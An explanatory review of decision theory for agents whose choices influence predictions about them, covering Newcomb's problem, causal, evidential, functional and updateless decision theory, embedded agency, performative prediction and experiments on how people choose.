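# Decision theory for agents whose own behaviour influences predictions of their preferences

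## How a prediction can depend on the agent it is about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In the textbook case, the world does not respond to the agent's way of thinking. Packing an umbrella, for example, has no effect on whether it rains. Choosing gets harder when a person or program predicts what the agent will do, or what it wants, and the prediction helps determine what the agent receives. The agent's habits and reasoning then affect its payoff by shaping the prediction. An agent that notices this has to account for it in the same reasoning that the predictor is trying to predict.

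In a mild form of the problem, a listener skips a song she likes because she expects her music service to take a full play as a request for many more like it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave this way. In the study, 750 participants used a purpose-built music player in two listening sessions. Before the second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who read that it mainly tracked "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly tracked listening time. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so the gap came from what participants believed about the algorithm. Nearly half the participants also reported behaving strategically on the platforms they normally used, and some said they ignored content they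 liked.

It is clearly common for predictions about people to influence the outcome, but a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects in machine learning, therefore goes too far when it claims that they occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

### The template

All these cases have the same structure. An agent runs a decision procedure A, which outputs an act a. A predictor F reads a description of A, such as its source code, or watches A behave, and outputs a forecast f. The payoff depends on both a and f.

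The forecast f can affect the payoff in two ways. In an *outcome loop*, the agent's utility function U stays fixed and f helps to determine the outcome, so the payoff is U(a, f). The skipped song is an example, because the listener's taste stays the same while the forecast of it determines what plays next. In a *goal loop*, f determines the utility function itself, so the payoff is U_f(a).

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a goal loop. A child will adopt whatever career goal a parent names. The mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so a child who wants to be a banker scores 10, while a child who wants to be a doctor scores 1. The child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. The parent's answer corresponds to f.

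If we define V(a, f) as U_f(a), a goal loop contains an outcome loop with payoff V, so it has the same difficulties. The agent still has to work out how f varies with what it does, and whether that variation gives it a reason to act. The child who maximises V asks the mother. But the 10 and the 1 are scores for two different goals, neither of which the child has yet, and the template gives no reason for the child to prefer the goal that is easier to score well on.

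### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

The standard example of an outcome loop is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in box B if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already left when the agent chooses.

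| | Forecast: one-box | Forecast: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor predicted, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet almost everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while almost everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000.

The main decision theories all tell the agent to maximise expected utility:

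EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical situation where the agent does a. The theories differ in how they construct that situation.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a). The agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

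*Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses P(o | do(a)). Computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets the act to a, cuts its links to whatever normally causes it, and updates only the act's effects. The act doesn't affect Box B's contents, so if p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) reduces the disagreement between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) to a single term. Let s be the hidden state of the world, which here includes the forecast. Both theories average P(o | s, a) over s, but EDT weights each state by P(s | a) and CDT weights it by P(s).

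*Functional decision theory* (FDT) intervenes somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a change in the output of its decision function, where CDT has it suppose a change in its physical act:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for its observations, and G for a graph of dependencies, including dependencies on the results of computations. The predictor's model of the agent depends on the same function as the agent's act, so the prediction changes along with the act. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

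*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is older. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines the agent as a program S that receives an input X and must return an output. The program considers what would follow, in every program that calls S or something logically equivalent to S, if S returned one output or another. A later version chooses a whole policy π, meaning a mapping from every possible input to an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its rule as

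EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the world might run and M(π, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements π. The agent finds the best policy once, before taking any input into account, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it gets.

Dai's example of counterfactual mugging shows why the order matters. An agent has $100, and a predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and reasons only from that point keeps its money. UDT pays because, against a reliable predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

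FDT and UDT are closely related. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) analyse FDT as a combination of two ideas: the agent chooses a decision rule without first updating on its observations, and it counts logical as well as physical effects. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) find the same two ideas in UDT.

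In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT, FDT and UDT recommend taking only box B. EDT makes this recommendation only if the agent is not already certain that it will take both boxes. An agent with that certainty assigns probability zero to taking only box B, so it cannot condition on doing so.

Philosophers have not settled who is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, considers the version with two transparent boxes and grants that one-boxers nearly always end up richer. It argues that two-boxing is still rational because it guarantees $1,000 more in the situation the agent actually faces. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a forecast act, however the agent arrived at it, so any agent can have the million by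 predictably taking one box. This answers the complaint that the problem is rigged against rational people, but it doesn't address the argument about the extra $1,000, so someone who thinks rationality concerns only what the agent can still change has no reason to concede.

### Causing a forecast, giving evidence about it, and being its model

The theories part company because an agent can bear on a forecast in quite different ways.

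The simplest kind of dependence is causal. When a listener skips a song, the service records the skip and the next recommendation changes. Causal decision theory (CDT) can treat this as ordinary planning. Cen and colleagues, for example, model a strategic user as someone who maximises total enjoyment over a series of recommendations, given a belief about how the algorithm responds.

An act can also be evidence of something it does not cause. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone offered a kitten would enjoy petting it, but people who pet kittens are more likely to carry the parasite. EDT advises against petting the kitten, even though abstaining would not cure an infection, while CDT advises petting it. If a predictor forecast petting from a blood test for the parasite, the act would be evidence about the forecast in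 the same way, even though the predictor used no information about how the agent reasons.

Finally, the predictor may run or model the agent's own procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can infer what the other displays, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. For example, what a scribe copies from a calculator's display also depends on the sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because choosing a green calculator in place of one would leave the other pink.

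| How the agent bears on the forecast | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act causes the forecast | counts | counts | counts |
| The act is only evidence about the forecast | ignored | counts | ignored |
| The predictor runs or models the agent's procedure | ignored | counts | counts |

Some evidentialists dispute the verdicts in their column. They argue that an agent who has already noticed its fondness for cats learns nothing more about the parasite by acting on that fondness. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the versions of EDT that use this defence also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

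A more basic weakness of FDT is that nobody yet knows how to tell the bottom two rows of the table apart in general. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could, in principle, estimate the probabilities EDT needs by observing similar agents, and those CDT needs by assigning acts to similar agents at random. No comparable procedure exists for finding out what depends on the output of a function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem matters in practice because real predictors combine methods. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a programmer forecasts an AI system's choices with 90% accuracy. The programmer may be partly simulating the system's reasoning and partly relying on a few telling traits.

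### Agents inside the world they reason about

Textbook decision theory treats choosing as maximising a function. The agent evaluates the payoff of each available act and takes the act with the highest payoff. This requires the agent to be clearly separate from the function.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded agent*, which means she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

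For Alexei, it makes sense to vary the act a while holding the rest of the world fixed. But Emmy's world may contain copies of her, or a predictor with a good model of her, so supposing something about her output may also mean supposing something about F. What she thinks she controls therefore depends partly on what she counts as herself. Also, if Emmy is deterministic and knows herself well enough to know which act she will perform, every other act has probability zero and conditioning on it is undefined.

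Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known ideal of a general learning agent, considers every computable environment and plans for the highest expected reward, but it is not part of any of those environments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the obvious fix of having the agent predict its own actions with the same model it uses for its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, the modified agent can fail to learn even an environment that just echoes each action back. It is not known whether the agent can also fail when it picks its own actions.

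*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth. The paper constructs a class of hypotheses that meets this condition, but only for idealised agents that could not be run in practice. The agents treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, much as in EDT, so two copies in a prisoner's dilemma can each have good reason to cooperate.

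### Forecasts that come true

A *consistent prediction* is one that comes true given its own effects on the agent. If R(f) is what the agent does when the prediction is f, then f is consistent when R(f) = f.

An agent choosing between two acts can respond to a forecast of its choice in only four ways. If it always one-boxes or always two-boxes, only one forecast would be correct. If it always does what was forecast, either forecast would be correct. If it always does the opposite, no forecast it is shown can be correct. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a problem may contradict itself if it simply stipulates an accurate predictor and then lets the agent see the forecast. They propose that the predictor instead forecast the agent's decision rule, such as what it would do on seeing a full box.

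In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent never sees the prediction, so exactly one prediction is consistent with each fixed decision procedure. If the procedure is not fixed, there are two consistent pairs of action and box contents, one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. EDT and FDT in effect let the agent choose between these pairs, while CDT does not.

The predictor can be the agent itself. Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* discusses theories on which what a person ought to do depends on what they believe they will do. The agent's expectation about itself then takes the place of f, and this expectation may have no stable value.

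Expressing forecasts as probabilities can guarantee a consistent prediction, meaning one that matches the outcome it produces. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts defeat themselves because people react to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Let the forecast f and the resulting outcome R(f) both be numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal of the unit square, where R(f) = f, so at least one consistent prediction exists. If R is not continuous, there may be none. For example, a contrarian who one-boxes exactly when the forecast probability of one-boxing is below one half has no consistent prediction, because the graph of R jumps over the diagonal. If the contrarian instead randomises, one-boxing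 with probability 1 − f, a forecast of one half is consistent.

If any change in f also produces a proportionally smaller change in R(f), there is exactly one consistent prediction. Even then, a predictor may have reason to announce something else. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 0.1 + 0.8f when the published forecast is f. The only consistent forecast is 0.5. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between forecast and result, it earns an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 1 raises the chance of winning to 0.9 and earns an expected penalty of only 0.1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring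 forecast is almost never the consistent one. A predictor can improve its record by learning what people are like, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*.

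## Newcomb's problem when the predictor makes mistakes

Newcomb's problem divides the decision theories even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is correct given the act the agent takes, and suppose for now that r is the same for both acts. Evidential decision theory (EDT) then gives the acts these values:

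One box: r × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000

At r = 0.99, the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The gap shrinks as r falls and reaches zero at r = 0.5005. EDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy above that. If box A holds S and box B holds either L or nothing, the threshold is 1/2 + S/(2L), so it depends only on the ratio of S to L. The threshold is 0.55 when S = $1,000 and L = $10,000, and two thirds when S = $1 and L = $3.

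The dominance argument for taking both boxes holds for every value of r, because causal decision theory (CDT) values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the prediction. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into box B. Whatever the friend sees, they will want the agent to take both.

Neither theory's advice changes when the predictor's accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.99, although many people's answers might. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 0.6. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks Nozick was mistaken, and points out that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Someone who takes both boxes at 0.6 but one box at 0.99 follows neither theory, unless she doubts that the predictor's record applies to her.

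### What the accuracy figure leaves out

A predictor's high overall success rate does not guarantee that an agent's choice is evidence about what is in the boxes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that he saw nothing puzzling about a 90% accurate predictor when he first encountered the problem. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could reach that accuracy by always forecasting two-boxing. All of its errors would then be about agents who take one box, and those agents would learn nothing from their choice about what is inside.

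If r₁ is the accuracy for one-boxers and r₂ the accuracy for two-boxers, EDT recommends one box when r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1 + S/L, which is 1.001 at the usual stakes. If a predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, r₁ + r₂ is exactly 1, however often it is right, so EDT recommends two boxes. Neal illustrates an odd consequence of the rule with r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.9. EDT recommends one box because taking it raises the chance of a million from 10% to 20%, even though the agent gives up a guaranteed $1,000 and will probably leave with nothing.

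An agent may also know things about herself that make the predictor's general record irrelevant. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle on a game show is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. She takes both boxes, finds box B empty, and looks foolish. But her classmates had just been scoffing at a one-boxer, so before choosing she could work out that the oracle expects philosophy students to two-box and that her box B was already empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends one box only if her act is still good evidence about the forecast given everything else she knows.

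### Forecasts from a statistical profile

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, regards even a 90% accurate predictor as science fiction. Neal responds with a less accurate predictor that somebody could build today. It sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, and how large their brain is. It then estimates what share of each category takes one box, and predicts each person's choice from their category alone.

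In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts each category's majority choice, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can be equally accurate for both by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77% for both, far above 0.5005.

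To collect its data, the predictor has to deceive its first subjects into believing that it is already accurate, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money. Their choices may also depend on how accurate they think it is, so the predictor needs to state an accuracy that it will achieve if people believe it. Such a figure is a consistent prediction about accuracy. Neal concedes that there may be none above chance. People told 0.7 might behave in a way that lets the predictor achieve only 0.65, people told 0.65 might let it achieve only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely, since people who trust the predictor less will probably two-box more often but need not become harder to predict.

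If participants don't know their own category, each should believe that the forecast about her is correct with probability r. Private knowledge can change this probability, as in one of Neal's calculations, where r is 0.7 and a participant has a trait, unknown to the predictor, that 20% of people share. If she has no idea how people with the trait tend to choose, she should put the probability of a correct forecast at 0.56, while someone without the trait should put it at 0.73. At the usual stakes, EDT still recommends taking one box to both. With stakes of $1 and $3, it would recommend this only to the person without the trait.

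Neal argues that people should take both boxes against this predictor. The payoffs in the two-category example below show what the disagreement is about.

| | Share who one-box | Chance that box B is full | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger category** | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| **Smaller category** | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
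| **Everyone** | 15% | 31.1% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better by $1,000 within each category, but one-boxers do better by more than half a million dollars across the whole population, because most of them belong to the category whose boxes are always full. A participant who doesn't know her category can treat her choice as evidence about it, so EDT recommends one-boxing, based on the population figures in the bottom row. CDT recommends two-boxing because she is already in one of the two categories, and taking both boxes pays more in either.

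Neal's argument for the causal reading starts from the smoking lesion, which has the same structure as the case of the parasite and the kitten. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Evidentialists can agree if the smoker has already noticed her craving. They give the same reply about a fondness for cats, and philosophers call it the tickle defence. Neal blocks it by supposing that everyone craves cigarettes equally and that the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. EDT then seems to advise against smoking, and he expects most people to think this advice is still wrong.

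He next considers an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. It fills everyone's box B if most people would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it favours. Someone who considers herself typical will think box B is 80% likely to be full if she takes one box and 80% likely to be empty if she takes both, so EDT recommends one box. But everyone's box B has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

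One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The question has no force in the impersonal problem, but it has some when forecasts are individual, because one-boxers then do leave richer on average. Neal answers that they owe their wealth to whatever put them in a favourable category. The causes may be too numerous and obscure to trace, but a participant who could trace them would take both boxes whatever they turned out to be, so she should take both without tracing them.

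Ahmed rejects that last inference. The philosopher John Pollock had imagined a case in which the forecast depended on a gene and a participant could take a test for it. Pollock thought she would take both boxes whatever the result, and should therefore take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Her act is evidence of what is in the box only before she takes the test, so different acts can be rational before and after it. Assuming that this change doesn't matter means assuming that EDT is false.

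The reply is consistent, but it means that EDT can recommend refusing free information, and even paying to avoid it. Suppose a participant in the two-category example can learn her category for free. If she stays ignorant and takes one box, her expected payoff under EDT is $770,000. If she learns her category, she will take both boxes, so her expected payoff before she hears the result is about $312,000. Ahmed and Huw Price defend one-boxing by pointing to its better average return, but the table contains more than one average, and they would still need to show that the bottom row is the right one to use.

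Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses only brain size and place of birth, because the prediction then doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. Its recommendation is less clear when the predictor's data come from people who reasoned about the same problem. If some of them reasoned exactly as the agent does, her procedure's output helped shape the data. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how similar two people's reasoning must be for this to count.

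### Near copies

A person who reasons much like the agent can serve as an imperfect model of her. The philosopher David Lewis used this to argue that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. In Neal's version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each choose between sending the other $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000 for herself. Each does better by keeping the $1,000, whatever the other does. EDT recommends sending the million if a player's own choice predicts the other's with average accuracy above 0.5005.

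Very little similarity is needed to reach that figure. Suppose Alice has no idea whether people like her and Sue tend to cooperate. Her own choice then counts as one observation of such a person. Neal calculates that this observation shifts her expectations about Sue enough for EDT to recommend cooperation, unless she already knows as much as she would from watching about 1,000 similar people split evenly. Neal still thinks both women should keep the $1,000. He treats the case as an impersonal Newcomb problem because Sue is no better a model of Alice than of any other embezzler of the same type.

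He also describes an election in which this kind of evidence leads EDT to give strange advice. A voter is liberal because she is tolerant, but she is also conscientious, a trait that makes most people conservative. Her decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the candidate she opposes. EDT therefore advises her to stay at home, even if voting is almost no trouble for her. The example depends on stipulating that her decision is not evidence of how many less conscientious liberals will vote.

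FDT requires a forecast that depends on the output of the agent's procedure, which is a more specific condition than similarity. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, while its control over approximate models should "drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases". They don't defend the idea and immediately ask how it would work.

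In a simple model of error, the forecast matches the output of the agent's procedure with probability c and is otherwise decided by a coin toss, so its accuracy is r = (1 + c)/2. If the procedure outputs one-boxing instead of two-boxing, the chance of a full box rises by c. That rise is a natural measure of the agent's control, and it falls linearly as the noise increases, with no sharp drop. FDT recommends one-boxing when c × L is greater than S. At the usual stakes, this means c must be above 0.001, which again corresponds to an accuracy above 0.5005.

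When the predictor's errors are systematic, however, whether the agent's control over the forecast drops sharply depends on where the predictor's model differs from the agent. Overall similarity is a poor guide to this. A near copy might agree with the agent on a thousand other decisions but differ in the one step that settles this one, and the agent would then have no control over the forecast. A crude model that represents only that step could give the agent almost complete control.

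Accuracy is no better a guide, since a noisy copy with r = 0.99 has c = 0.98, while a statistical profile could be just as accurate with c = 0. Soares and Fallenstein's programmer, who predicts an AI system's choices with 90% accuracy by combining simulation with telltale traits, falls between the two. At the usual stakes, FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation contributes more than one part in a thousand. With stakes of $1 and $3, it would have to contribute more than a third, and the programmer would need to know much more about where the accuracy comes from.

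### Full simulations

Neal thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy such as 0.9999 only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. A choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation, and sorting people into categories can't account for such details. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated person is conscious too and cannot tell that she is a simulation. Anyone deciding which boxes to take then has to allow that she may be the simulation.

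This changes what her choice can cause. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real box B. With equal probabilities, CDT calculates the advantage of one-boxing as

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

EDT also recommends one box, with an advantage of r × $999,000. CDT's figure doesn't depend on r, because if she is the simulation, her choice fully determines the forecast, whether or not the real participant then makes the same choice. Noise that makes the simulation and the participant choose differently therefore doesn't weaken the causal case for one box.

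The result depends on the simulated person caring about the real one's money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to, since the two are nearly identical and neither knows which she is. If she doesn't care, CDT again recommends taking both boxes. It also does if the simulation is unconscious, because an agent who knows she is conscious can then conclude that she is real. CDT's advice therefore depends on whether the simulation is conscious, which is disputed. FDT recommends taking one box in either case, provided the simulation computes the same decision function.

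Such simulations of human beings may be impossible. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows how accurate an imperfect copy could be. Software running on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy exactly, but Neal treats that case as a separate problem because it isn't clear whether two identical runs would amount to two minds or one.

A predictor with unreliable simulations might run several and go by the majority. Neal considers three simulations, and supposes that the real participant and all three simulated ones take one box with the same probability p, each using their own random draw. The chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

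q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The payoff is highest at p = 0.99983. Randomising helps because a single deviation doesn't change the majority vote. If each participant two-boxes with a small probability e, the real one gains an average of $1,000 × e from box A. Box B is empty only if at least two simulations two-box, which has a probability of about 3e² and costs an average of about $3,000,000 × e². The gain exceeds the cost when e is small enough, but the difference is at most eight cents. With $1 in box A and $3 in box B, the best p is about 0.94 and the net gain is three cents on three dollars.

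A participant who follows CDT and doesn't know whether she is real or simulated reaches the same value of p. She has a one in four chance of being real. If she is a simulation, her vote matters only when the other two disagree. If everyone were certain to take one box, no single vote would change the forecast, although the simulations decide it together, and she would expect to gain $250 by taking both boxes. She is indifferent between the acts when p is about 0.99983.

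Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must always make the same choice. This is a fair objection to a theory that allows only definite acts, but an FDT agent can choose the value of p as the output of the shared procedure, and then reaches the same answer. Nozick's original problem ruled out this option by having the predictor leave box B empty whenever it foresaw a random choice, a restriction Neal finds unmotivated.

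### How a theory's followers would fare

Both sides of the argument about who ends up rich assume they know what it means for a decision theory to do well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that the literature rarely defines this, and proposes a measure based on a policymaker who considers making a whole population follow some theory d, perhaps through education. The theory's score is E(U(d)), the average utility people would then receive.

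Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, under which an agent should maximise its own utility. On his definitions, an agent following EDT or CDT instead maximises an average over the population it belongs to. Suppose smoking would make 70% of people better off and 30% worse off. If everyone has accurate beliefs about the population and follows CDT, they will all smoke, which is the wrong choice for 30% of them. Under personal decision theory, each person should do what suits them.

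In Sjölander's formal model, an agent is a particular set of values ε for all the background factors that affect its situation. Personal decision theory recommends the act a with the highest expected U(a, ε), given ε. He proves that no theory scores higher if each agent's beliefs about the quantities its theory uses are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act it recommends. The first condition is very strong. An agent with correct beliefs about U(a, ε) knows exactly what it would get from each act, so in Newcomb's problem it would already know what was in the box. It is therefore unsurprising that no theory does better.

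Newcomb's problem can also break the second condition, because the predictor may be able to detect which theory a person follows and fill the box accordingly. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, while EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if the policymaker switched everyone from EDT to CDT. Sjölander shows that CDT scores higher when

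Δ < S/L,

which is 0.001 at the usual stakes. If the predictor uses only facts such as age and education, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000, however accurate the forecasts were before the switch. If the predictor remains accurate at rate r after the switch, Δ is 2r − 1 and CDT wins only when r is below 0.5005.

The threshold is the same as in the evidential calculation, but it now applies to a causal quantity. Two predictors with identical records can have very different values of Δ, and past forecasts can't reveal the difference if nobody ever changed how the participants decide. The measure doesn't settle what a participant should do once she is in front of the boxes, because she acts after the predictor has made its forecast, while the policymaker acts before. A two-boxer can therefore agree that schools should teach one-boxing and still think she should take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

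### What people do

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a Newcomb problem with real money. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only box B when told that an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what was in the box (p = 0.025). No prediction took place in either condition. The supposed AI always forecast one-boxing, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers $4.

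The second study had 601 participants, some of whom first chatted with a language model that asked them about their decisions. Of those who chatted, 42% took one box, compared with 45% of those who only read that an AI had made a prediction. When a random generator replaced the AI, 15.3% took one box, with or without a comparable interaction. In the pooled data from both studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39.

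The stakes make it doubtful that these results show many people are evidentialists. With $1 and $3 in the boxes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants on average thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. Some participants will have thought the AI more accurate than that, but one-boxers and two-boxers didn't differ significantly in how accurate they thought it was.

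Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also feel bound to act as they expect themselves to act, which makes the forecast seem tied to the choice. Their model of this idea fits the data only slightly better than a purely evidential one, and it estimates the strength of the feeling from the same choices the feeling is supposed to explain. Some participants gave explanations that fit neither theory. They said they took one box because they expected the AI to forecast that they would play safe and take both, but in that case box B would have been empty.

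The paper estimates that the shift towards one-boxing cost between 10.7% and 42.9% of earnings, depending on which choice the AI always forecasts. The shift lost money only because the AI was fake. Against a predictor that was right more than two thirds of the time, one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers on average.

The effect also appeared in hypothetical stories about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work. Participants chose the equivalent of one-boxing in 10.6% of cases with no predictor, 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI. In a final study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the forecast after each one. When the AI always forecast two-boxing, one-boxing became less common, and the share of correct forecasts across the whole study rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI didn't change. Naito and Shirado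 compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who keep finding box B empty learn to take the dollar, but this doesn't explain why 30.6% still took one box in the last round, twice the share in the earlier study with a random generator.

Older surveys found even more one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists three: 74% of the 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1974, 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment, and 65% of 40 participants in a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. One possible explanation is that people believe, perhaps without noticing it, that their choice affects the forecast that was already made.

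The paper's own two experiments tested this with a version in which a game-show contestant can accept or refuse $1,000. In the first, 84.8% refused the money, which is equivalent to one-boxing. The second added a sentence explaining that the machine made its forecast from information it had collected before the show. It also asked participants about all four combinations of forecast and choice, while the first had asked only about the two in which the forecast was right. In the second experiment, 66.3% took the money. The researchers suspect that the questions mattered more than the sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had given a similar explanation and still found a majority of one-boxers. The reversal may also partly reflect who remained in each sample, because the experiments recruited from different websites and strict comprehension checks left only 99 of 343 people in the first and 92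 of 320 in the second.

The second experiment also casts doubt on whether people two-box for the reasons CDT's defenders give. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, argues that a two-boxer should be pleased to learn that she had taken one box, since she would then probably be rich, but should still think it the wrong choice. When participants imagined waking up with no memory of their decision, 91.8% of the two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Most of them evidently chose as CDT recommends without drawing its defenders' distinction between good news and a good choice.

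Choice frequencies count against Nozick's presumption that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and they show whether groups differ enough for a statistical predictor to work. They can't show which choice is rational, because the majority choice can flip after two extra questions and a sentence of explanation, and a one-boxer may be following EDT, believing in backward causation, or simply gambling. Earnings can't show this either when the experimenter decides in advance what every box will contain.

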